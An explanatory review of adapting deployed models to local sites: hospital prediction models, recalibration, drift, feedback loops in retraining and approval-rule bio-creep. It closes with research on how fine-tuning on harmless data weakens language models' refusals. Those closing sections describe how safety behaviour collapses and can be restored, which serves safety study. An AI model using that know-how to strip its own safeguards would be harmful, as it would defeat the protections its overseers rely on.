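# Fine-tuning and retraining deployed AI models on local data: how behaviour changes between sites and how it is checked

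## What adapting a model to a site involves

Local adaptation means changing a shared AI model with data from the place that uses it. A company or research group trains a base model and supplies it to many sites, such as hospitals, factories and shops. Each site, or the supplier, then adjusts the local copy. The adjustment may be as small as changing the score at which an alarm sounds, or as large as retraining the whole model on the site's records. Afterwards, the sites run slightly different models under the same product name. Medicine has some of the best-documented cases because hospitals record what later happened to the patients a model scored.

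### One model at several hospitals

A hospital network in Middle Tennessee uses a single index, LACE+, to predict which patients will have an unplanned readmission or die within 30 days of discharge. The network has an urban academic medical centre and two smaller hospitals in mostly rural areas. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) compared the index's predictions with actual readmissions at all three.

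They used two measures, AUROC and calibration. AUROC, which many medical papers call the C-statistic, is the probability that a model scores a random true case (here, a patient who returned) above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should return.

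AUROC differed by up to about 12% between the three hospitals, and the large urban centre did not have the highest. Calibration differed more. When the researchers adjusted the predictions using the urban centre's data, the adjusted predictions fitted the two rural hospitals less well than the urban one.

Some of this variation comes from the patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model in the study had a higher AUROC at the specialist centres. AUROC also tends to be lower where patients resemble one another, because they receive similar scores.

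A model can also come to depend on a site's equipment without anyone intending it. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep-learning model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched the fracture and non-fracture cases on age, sex and other patient traits, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill came from clues that will not be the same at another hospital with other scanners.

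Record-keeping also varies between sites. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a model that finds self-harm cases in emergency nurses' notes at a Melbourne hospital and ran it at a regional hospital 150 km outside the city. The regional notes averaged 277 characters, against 130 in Melbourne, and self-harm there more often involved taking medication. The model's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes, fell from 0.84 to 0.78. The same team had labelled both sets of notes using the same definitions, so different labelling rules cannot explain the drop.

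Hospitals define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in several ways, and models trained under one definition have transferred poorly to hospitals that use another, according to a 2026 consensus paper by Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*. The UK medicines regulator hosted the expert group behind the paper. Differing definitions matter for products such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have installed.

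Conditions also change at a single hospital over time. Van Calster and colleagues cite the record of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, meaning it still ranked patients by risk in roughly the right order even as it overestimated death rates by more. Using a model can also make its predictions less accurate, since staff who act on a high-risk score may prevent the predicted event.

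Van Calster and colleagues conclude from such cases that nobody can validate a prediction model once and for all. A test at one hospital shows only how the model performed there during that period, so they recommend a local study before use at any new site. Some models do keep their performance over time. Rozova and colleagues' model held its 0.84 at the Melbourne hospital over the following four years. Van Calster and colleagues also grant that good results at tens of varied sites would be reassuring, but they caution that the next site could still differ.

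### Alerts and refusals

AUROC is a poor guide to what staff experience, which depends heavily on how many alerts are false. Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alerts that are correct. In *Learning from drops*, Andueza, Villoslada-Blanco and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cancer blood test with an AUROC of 0.90, set so that it catches 60% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. If 1,000 people are screened and 1% have cancer, the test finds about 6 of the 10 cancers and raises about 50 false alarms, a positive predictive value of about 11%. In a clinic where 10% of people have cancer, the same test, unchanged, finds 60 cancers per 1,000 people and raises 45 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 57%.

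Language models, which write text rather than score patients, need other measures. One is the refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines. Testers usually count a higher rate as safer when the requests are harmful, such as asking for help with a crime, but a high rate on harmless requests is a fault. The rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers asked.

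### From a new threshold to a new model

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 ways of changing a model after its initial training. It classifies each by what it changes, its goal, the data it needs, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects and which types of model it suits. Knowing seven kinds of change is enough to follow most work on local adaptation.

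| Change | What changes in the model | Who usually makes it | Can it reorder a site's patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Only the score that triggers an alert | Site, or vendor on clinical advice | No |
| Recalibration | One or two numbers applied to the finished score | Site's analysts or vendor | No |
| Adapter (LoRA) | A small set of added weights; the base weights stay fixed | Site or vendor | Yes |
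| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, starting from the base model's values | Vendor, or a site with its own engineers | Yes |
| Retraining from scratch | All the weights, starting afresh | Vendor, or a site using the vendor's tools | Yes |
| Continual learning | Some or all weights, again and again as data arrive | Automatic process that the vendor or site sets up | Yes, at any update |
| Federated learning | The weights of one model that all the sites share | Automatic process across sites, with a coordinator | Yes |

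Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A large language model holds them in big matrices. An adapter leaves each such matrix W unchanged; training instead fits two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, a typical small adapter adds about 66,000 numbers to the existing 16.8 million, or 0.4%. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly, which makes rollback easy. The effect on behaviour need not be small, and Afdideh and colleagues point out that an adapter can matter a great deal in use even though it takes little computing.

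Full fine-tuning overwrites the base weights, so a site can return to the original model only if someone has kept a copy. Retraining from scratch keeps the model's design but discards the weights learned in earlier training. Afdideh and colleagues use "retraining" more broadly, for any update of a trained model on newer data. Continual learning updates the model repeatedly in smaller steps. Its best-known risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new cases worsens performance on old ones.

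Federated learning lets sites train a shared model while keeping their patient records on site. A coordinator sends out the current model, each site trains it on local data and returns the changed weights, and the coordinator averages these into a new shared model before the next round. Afdideh and colleagues caution that privacy still depends on further safeguards. Sites get local versions only if they go on to adapt the shared model.

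Deployed systems often combine several changes. Afdideh and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a language model to draft radiology reports. An adapter trained on 5,000 of the hospital's reports specialises the model, a search step supplies passages from clinical guidelines, and standing instructions fix the format. The search step and the instructions affect what the doctor reads without changing the model's weights. If a vendor logs only that it "fine-tuned" a model on recent hospital data, an auditor cannot tell whether the vendor altered the base weights or added a removable adapter, or whether new guidelines were introduced through training or through search.

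Andueza and colleagues advise choosing the least complex of these updates that deals with the problem, because more complex updates estimate more parameters and so need more data. This advice is easier to follow for traditional models than for neural networks. In *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers and found no methods for updating deep neural networks.

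### Recalibration and fine-tuning compared

Recalibration takes the model's finished prediction p and converts it to a new one, p':

logit(p') = a + b·logit(p)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Analysts fit a and b to the site's outcomes. Changing a moves all predictions up or down, and changing b widens or narrows their spread.

Suppose a site finds that a = −0.7 and b = 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25 and a logit of −1.39. Adding −0.7 gives −2.09, which converts back to a risk of about 11%. A patient at 50% moves to 33%. Everyone's risk falls, but the patients stay in the same order, as they would for any positive b, so AUROC doesn't change. The alerts can still change. If the hospital keeps an alert threshold of 15%, the patient who was at 20% no longer triggers an alert. Leaving the predictions alone and raising the threshold to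 26% would have flagged the same patients.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations*, applied this formula to equations for heart attack and stroke risk in 9,532 Chinese adults. An American, a Chinese and a Korean equation had almost identical AUROCs, between 0.775 and 0.777. The American one overestimated risk by 17%, the Chinese one underestimated it by 10%, and the Korean one came within 3%. Recalibration brought the Korean equation's average prediction into line with the observed rate. Its AUROC stayed at 0.775, because the formula leaves AUROC unchanged in any sample. With only 114 events, the observed rate has a standard error of roughly 9%, so the study is weak evidence about which equation fits best.

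The simplest version fixes b at 1 and fits only a. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes this as adding one correction term to the original equation and leaving every predictor's coefficient unchanged. Even this small change makes a model's predictions differ between sites. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* reports corrections of about −1.5 and −1.3 for one child triage model at two hospitals. A child with a 20% risk under the base model would then get 5.3% at the first hospital and 6.3% at the second. The corrected predictions fitted well at the second hospital. At the first, a statistical test still found a mismatch, probably because the predictions there were also too extreme, which only a change in b can correct.

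Small sites may lack enough data even to recalibrate a model. By the sample-size guidelines that Brown and colleagues used, the urban centre in Tennessee needed 14,224 cases to recalibrate and had 42,303. One rural hospital needed 16,461 and had 3,187, and the other needed 15,299 and had 905. Recalibrating on the few local cases brought calibration closer to the ideal, but the results varied more from year to year. Pooling all three hospitals' data hardly helped, because the urban centre contributed 88% to 97% of the cases.

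Fine-tuning changes the weights inside the model rather than adjusting its finished output. For example, an invented model adds two measurements, each with a weight of 1. Patient A has values of 2 and 0, for a total of 2, and patient B has 0 and 1.5, for a total of 1.5, so A ranks higher. If further training on local data shifts the weights to 0.7 and 1.2, A totals 1.4 and B totals 1.8, so B ranks higher. Recalibration could not have reversed their order with any choice of a and a positive b. The main attraction of fine-tuning is that it can correct a model that ranks a site's patients in the wrong order. But because the ranking can change, an acceptable average after fine-tuning does not guarantee that the same patients, or the same kinds of patient, still trigger alerts.

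### Data drift and behaviour drift

Data drift is a change in the data a model receives, either over time or between sites. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening AI whose recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, tripled after a software update to the mammography machines. The update slightly altered the images, but the model had not changed.

Behaviour drift is a change in what the model does after adaptation, including growing differences between the versions at different sites. The smallest example is a moved threshold, after which a scan that previously produced no alert can produce one. Rotalinti and colleagues call a moved threshold "concept drift", but that term more often refers to a change in how inputs relate to outcomes in the world, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses.

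Either kind of drift can cause a fall in performance. A fairly direct way to find out which one did is to run a stored set of past cases through the old and new versions of the model. If the outputs are identical, the model has not changed on those cases and the cause probably lies in the data. In practice the two kinds of drift often occur together, because sites adapt their models in response to data drift. Some of the resulting behaviour drift is intended, as when a hospital lowers a threshold to catch more cases of sepsis. Unintended changes are a harder problem, because they may affect cases that the stored set does not contain.

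## Theory and simulation: why local retraining changes more than intended

A hospital can follow its retraining procedure correctly, get good results on its own test cases, and still end up with a model that has changed in ways nobody checked. Theory and simulation suggest at least five reasons. Training can settle on any of several models that score equally well. It can overwrite abilities that the local cases don't require, or fit the noise in a small sample. Using the model can alter the records it is later trained on. And a series of small, permitted losses in performance can add up to a large one. Most of this work dates from before 2025, but later studies have checked some of it against hospital data, and a separate body of theory now covers language models.

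### Equal test scores, different models

Training a neural network involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training cases. A different seed produces different weights, often with the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The test score cannot distinguish between these models, so the one a site gets depends on chance.

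D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, early infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 if β is 1.2 and D is 1 day, and also if β is 0.25 and D is 20 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the one-day version predicts that about 1.5% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the 20-day version predicts about 48%. In their own simulations, the outcome depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

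The same ambiguity appeared in real genetic data. The team used UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores that predict pressure inside the eye. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so one can stand in for another, and each score used a different selection of stand-ins. All 1,000 did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants the researchers classed as "non-British". A score's rank in the British group barely predicted its rank in the other group, with a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

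D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned an image model 30 times from the same pre-trained weights, changing only the seed and how they set the initial values for fine-tuning. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 86.2%, give or take 0.09 points. They used stress tests to check behaviour that ordinary test data don't cover, such as accuracy on altered images or within one group of patients. They found evidence of underspecification in every field they examined, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

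Underspecification differs from the fault in the hip-fracture model described earlier, which used scanner details because they predicted fractures in its training data. Two models trained the same way on those data would probably share that weakness, whereas underspecified models can each have a different one. A hospital that retrains therefore cannot assume its new version has the strengths of the version someone else tested. The problem matters only where the new patients differ from the test patients in a way that makes the candidate models perform differently, and these experiments cannot predict how large that difference will be at a particular hospital. D'Amour and colleagues found reason to think developers can rule out the worse candidates without lowering the ordinary test score.

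### Abilities that the local data never use

The early layers of a neural network turn an image or a record into features, intermediate numbers such as the strength of an edge in a picture. The last layer combines the features into an answer. A site that gives the model a new task usually adds an untrained last layer and then fine-tunes all the layers together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) showed how this can worsen the model's answers on unfamiliar cases.

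A toy model shows how this happens. Its prediction is v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are measurements, b₁ and b₂ are feature weights that the base model has set to 1, and v is the new last layer, which starts at 0. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂, but at this site x₂ is 0 for everyone. Training adjusts v and b₁ together until v × b₁ equals 1, which with small steps happens at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Every local prediction is now correct, so no test on the site's past cases could reveal an error. But b₂ is still 1, because x₂ was 0 in all the training cases, and a later patient with x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0 gets a prediction of 0.79 instead of 1.

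Kumar and colleagues found that the distortion occurs even with infinitesimally small training steps, so lowering the learning rate does not prevent it. They propose training only the last layer first, with the features frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the toy model, v would rise to 1 in the first stage, and nothing would remain to correct in the second. In their experiments, this two-stage method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on data both like and unlike the training set. Freezing the features permanently also preserves accuracy on unfamiliar cases, but it lowers local accuracy somewhat because the features cannot adapt to the site.

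The result applies when unfamiliar cases differ substantially from the local ones, and the argument depends on the last layer starting untrained. A site that keeps the existing last layer starts with one that already fits the earlier layers, so this effect should be smaller. More general catastrophic forgetting can still occur. If one weight serves both the common local cases and a rare type missing from the local data, training will move the weight to suit the common cases.

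### Too few local cases

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 relevant patients a year, and about 100 of them (5%) have the event that a model predicts. Its analysts use the simplest form of recalibration, fitting a single correction to the average risk. Even if the base model was already right, chance will push the corrected odds up or down, usually by less than 20%.

In a group of 100 of these patients, such as those who speak a minority language, about five should have the event. Chance alone will produce two or fewer events, or eight or more, in roughly one year out of four. An analyst who fitted a separate correction for this group could therefore estimate its average risk at 2% or 8% when the true figure is 5%. Twenty hospitals with identical patient populations would end up with twenty different models, and the differences would be largest for the smallest groups. Fine-tuning estimates far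 more numbers from the same few events, so the danger of such errors is greater unless the training method keeps the weights near their starting values.

The two rural hospitals in the Tennessee study had too few cases even to recalibrate. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) points out that small samples also make it hard to tell whether an update has helped, because measured performance varies so much that a hospital can't distinguish deterioration from noise. The paper uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes more in some groups of patients than in others. It also suggests that small hospitals monitor and update models jointly, through the regional exchanges that already share health records.

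Statisticians often deal with small samples by pulling each local estimate towards the base model's value unless the local data strongly contradict it. This makes the estimates more stable, but if the base model was wrong about a small group, much of that error remains.

### Records that the model has already changed

Staff act on a model's predictions, which creates another problem that more data would not solve. Suppose 1,000 patients enter a ward and 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100. Treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 80, so the hospital's records show only 60 patients deteriorating.

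| Group | Patients | Would deteriorate untreated | Recorded events | Risk if untreated | Risk in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 80 | 40 | 40% | 20% |
| Not flagged | 800 | 20 | 20 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 10% | 6% |

A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk for patients like the flagged ones at about 20%, half the true figure. If the alert threshold is 30%, these patients will no longer trigger alerts. Staff will stop giving them the extra treatment, and the 40 people it would have saved will deteriorate. The following year's records will show the full risk again, and retraining on them would bring the alerts back.

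The original model also looks worse than it is. In the records, its positive predictive value is 20% instead of 40%, and it appears to have caught 40 of 60 events instead of 80 of 100. A hospital that sees those figures may decide to retrain the model, even though they are lower because the model has been working. Davis and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in practice at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which uses the LACE+ readmission index. In the last year of a four-year check, actual readmissions seemed to be falling relative to predicted ones, which they note could mean better care or worsening calibration.

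Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) argued in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that, in general, a score that guides treatment becomes one of the causes of the outcome. A new score fitted to those outcomes will be miscalibrated when it replaces the old one, because the old score no longer influences treatment.

How much harm this does depends on how often staff follow the alerts and how well the treatment works. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated a range of values for both, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Intensive care suits such a study because doctors there have the means and the time to change the outcome after a prediction, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*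 explains.

Vaid and colleagues held each model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, at 90% and measured its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly does not flag. After one round of retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of specificity, which means more false alarms. A death model also lost 8% to 15% when it was first trained after the hospital had begun using a model that predicts sudden kidney injury. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital could therefore contaminate the training data for one model by using another.

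No updating method worked in every simulated setting. The researchers recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a model has influenced. They also caution against giving up on such models. Co-author Girish Nadkarni says in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that the models need regular maintenance, like other medical tools. Leaving a model alone is not always safe either. Williams, Sinha and colleagues studied 455,496 emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia over six years and found substantial drift in the data (*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, 2026).

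A simulation of this kind has to assume how often treatment saves flagged patients, for example half the time, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know the real rate in advance. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. To measure the rate there, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. Of the rates the team simulated, a 10% chance that an alert saves the patient was closest to what they observed.

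At that rate, treatment in the worked example prevents 8 events instead of 40, and the recorded risk of flagged patients is 36% instead of 20%. Colacci and colleagues used their estimates to simulate retraining and found that each round lowered the model's AUROC by less than 2%, though the losses added up over repeated rounds. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Vaid and colleagues, who measured specificity at a fixed sensitivity. Still, the Toronto result is the better guide to a ward where alerts seldom change the outcome. The rate comes from a hundred alerts at one hospital and may differ elsewhere, and a more effective system would corrupt its own records faster.

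Colacci and colleagues tried removing the doubtful records, those of all patients who had an alert but no event, and report that this may help. In the worked example, however, it would remove 160 of the 200 flagged patients and leave 40, all of whom had events. A model trained on the remaining records could rank patients well and still greatly overstate the risk of those it flags. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2026) instead keep the treated patients and reweight them so that the data resemble what would have happened without the intervention. In tests on synthetic and real data, their method picked the better model more consistently than the standard approach of ignoring treated patients.

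### False alarms that come true

Feedback can also make flagged patients look sicker than they are. An intensive-care model might wrongly label a patient as terminally ill. If doctors then move the patient to palliative care and the patient dies, the record shows a correct prediction. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied only this problem in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, deliberately leaving out events that a model helps to prevent. Prevented events make flagged patients look safer than they are, and a real hospital's records may contain both kinds of error.

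In their simulation, when the model raises a false alarm by predicting death for a patient who would have survived, that patient is recorded as a death with probability p. All other records are accurate. The team trained models to predict death within 48 hours, using about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients. They updated the models on each year's records and tested them on the next year's, up to 2019. In most runs they set p to 1, the worst case, in which doctors never overrule the model and every false alarm is recorded as a death. The models deteriorated less when p was lower.

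A model's false positives distort its next training set most when events are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have an event and the model wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In the worst case, the next training set contains 99 false events alongside the 100 real ones, so about half of its recorded events are the model's mistakes.

Three choices affected how fast the models declined:

- **The alert threshold.** The threshold with the best initial balance of hits and false alarms wrongly flagged 19% of patients without the event. A stricter one that flagged 9% gave better performance on average after 2002.
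- **The size of the model.** When false alarms were common, a simple logistic regression held up much better than a network with four hidden layers. The network would have been the more accurate of the two, given enough data, if the records had been clean. Standard methods that stop a network from memorising its training data slowed the decline considerably.
- **The data kept for training.** Frequent updates did little extra harm when each one also used all the older records. They did more harm when the team discarded older records, because corrupted cases then made up a larger share of what was left.

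The third finding matters for sites that retrain only on their latest data to keep up with change, because they may be leaving out the only records that predate the model.

Local testing may miss this process because the errors are in the outcomes the hospital uses to check its model. Measured performance can hold steady or improve while true performance falls. A silent trial, in which the model runs but staff don't see its predictions, cannot detect the problem either, because the loop starts only when staff act on those predictions. Adam and colleagues tried several automatic ways to find the corrupted records, and on one of their datasets none did better than guessing. Their most effective countermeasure on the hospital data was to retrain without any of the patients the model had flagged.

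A related loop arises when a model writes text or labels that later become training data, as could happen if a hospital fine-tuned a report-drafting model on reports the model had helped write. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) presents theory and experiments on this setting. Retraining can make such a model more useful even as it amplifies bias. The bias stays bounded if the model remains well calibrated, which tends to hold when it samples its answers. Suppose 70% of past reports use one phrase and 30% use another. A model that always picks the likelier phrase will push that phrase's share to 100%, while one that uses each phrase in proportion will keep it near 70%.

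### Small losses that add up

A site or vendor that retrains often needs a rule for accepting each new version, and a natural one is that the update must not be noticeably worse than the version in use. If the rule allows a loss of one percentage point, ten updates in a row can each pass and leave the model ten points worse than the original. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep, from trials in which each new drug only had to be about as good as the last.

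In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) used simulations to test whether a series of approved updates could make medical AI worse. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers release changes without a new review if they followed rules agreed in advance. In the simulated approval rule, an update had to improve either sensitivity or specificity and could lose up to five points on the other. The simulated manufacturer exploited this by submitting models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, switching the two measures each time. Over 200 rounds, a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version accepted 9.9 models on average, counting the first. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%.

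A model can also degrade because an update that makes it worse passes a statistical test by chance. If each such update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.

Feng and colleagues designed that sequence of models to provoke bio-creep, so it cannot show how often performance declines across real updates. They note that the decline could happen unintentionally, for example if a manufacturer simplifies a model to use fewer measurements. In another of their simulations, the early updates were real improvements, and the same lenient policy ended with both measures at 80%, compared with 70% for a model that nobody updated. The loss in the first simulation almost disappeared when each update had to match every previously approved version. This stricter rule's guarantee holds only if the patient data do not shift over time, but sites usually retrain because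 their data have shifted. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the guarantee's limit, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) starts from it.

### How harmless fine-tuning could erode a language model's safety

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on harmless text can unintentionally weaken those refusals. This puzzled researchers because a simple geometric argument suggests it should hardly ever happen.

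The argument treats a model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and fine-tuning as a step that moves the point. It assumes that only a few directions of movement affect safety. If the step is random, the share of its squared length that falls in those directions is, on average, the number of safety directions divided by the total number of dimensions. With 1,000 safety directions and a billion weights, that is one part in a million. By this argument, training on arithmetic problems or meeting notes should leave safety almost untouched.

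Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, reply that training steps are not random and that the path of training bends. Their theory covers models that meet three conditions:

- Safety depends strongly on a small set of directions and hardly at all on the rest.
- The first steps of fine-tuning almost entirely miss those directions.
- As the other weights change, the slope that training follows turns towards the safety directions.

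A model with two weights, x and y, can show how the path of training bends towards a weight that affects safety. Safety depends only on y, and both weights start at 0. Fine-tuning tries to reduce the quantity −x − 0.1xy. At the start, changing y has no effect on this quantity, so training moves only x, and a check of the first step would find no threat to safety. Once x rises above 0, increasing y also reduces the quantity, so training starts to increase y as well. After training for time t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t².

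The damage to safety near the starting point grows with the square of the distance moved in a sensitive direction. Since y grows with t², the damage grows with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law, as a lower bound on the damage early in training. They argue that it explains why safety often seems to hold for a while and then fail abruptly. Some defences identify the sensitive directions once, before training, and block movement along them. Springer and colleagues conclude that such a defence has to keep updating the directions it blocks, because the slope and the sensitive directions both change during training.

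The proof assumes that the base model already meets its safety goals perfectly (a weaker version of this assumption is enough), that the functions involved are smooth, and that training takes infinitely small steps. It also takes the three conditions as given. Springer and colleagues confirmed the first on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. The third is central to the theory, but they could not measure it because the calculation needs too much computing power. Instead, they used a simpler measure of how far each fine-tuning run had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. This overlap mostly separated the harmful training sets from the benign ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA adapters.

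The paper describes the loss of safety as inevitable under its conditions and reports that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but its table includes exceptions. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the LLaMA model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or arithmetic. These results are consistent with the theory if the bend was very weak in those runs, but that can't be checked without measuring the bend.

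### Does safety have its own part of the weights?

Springer and colleagues' account builds on an earlier pruning study, in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% made almost no difference. If safety behaviour depends on a small, separate part of the model, a vendor could lock that part and let each hospital or shop train the rest.

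Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety depends on few directions. They measured how sharply a model's answers respond to changes in its weights. The single most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured response for refusals and 27% for science questions.

Springer and colleagues describe an aligned model as sitting in a sharply curved, brittle spot, but Guo and colleagues found that safety training made one model's refusals about 100 times less sensitive to weight changes across most of the network. Fine-tuning made them more sensitive again. After 100 harmless examples, last-layer sensitivity had risen 11-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

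On this account, fine-tuning leaves the model's internal recognition of a harmful request largely intact but disrupts the late step that turns recognition into a refusal. Guo and colleagues tracked the signals for refusing and complying from layer to layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. Swapping late-layer activity between the safe and fine-tuned models could switch the behaviour between refusing and complying. A few safety examples restored refusals. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase partly restored them, cutting successful attacks by 50% without changing any weights. These recoveries would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognise harmful requests.

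The two teams' results also conflict on whether the choice of training data matters. Guo and colleagues found similar damage from random examples and from examples chosen for high or low conflict with safety. When Springer and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaMA, 100 examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful training raised the harmfulness score to 3.70, while 100 random examples from the same dataset raised it to 1.76.

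Neither paper establishes that safety is separable from ordinary skills, because the few directions that refusals depend on may also serve other purposes. Springer and colleagues cite work suggesting that different tasks share a small set of directions in the weights, and Guo and colleagues cite a finding that narrow fine-tuning breaks safety when it interferes with shared dimensions. If safety and ordinary skills do overlap, locking the safety directions would also limit what a site can teach its model. For a site that has already fine-tuned, Guo and colleagues' results favour the less demanding option of adding a small number of safety examples afterwards. They also found that LoRA adapters reduced the early damage, but that this protection weakened as the training data grew.

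## Experiments: language models fine-tuned on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the first experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, each for one pass through the data. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5.

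Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised the share of its answers that got the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning it on Dolly raised the share from 4.5% to 23.9%. The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. For Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly, and from 0% to 18.8% after training to answer questions about pictures.

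Both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful requests, whichever harmless dataset they were fine-tuned on. With the same data, larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. A site's engineers choose these settings to make the model learn its task, and may not think of them as safety decisions.

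### The subject of the data is a poor guide

Later experiments compared more models and more kinds of data. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used their software library, SafeTune, to fine-tune four open models with the same recipe. They trained LoRA adapters for one epoch on up to five kinds of harmless data per model, which gave 16 combinations of model and data. For each combination, they averaged the refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives that average before training and its change after training, in percentage points. The number before the B in a model's name is its approximate size in billions of weights.

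| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

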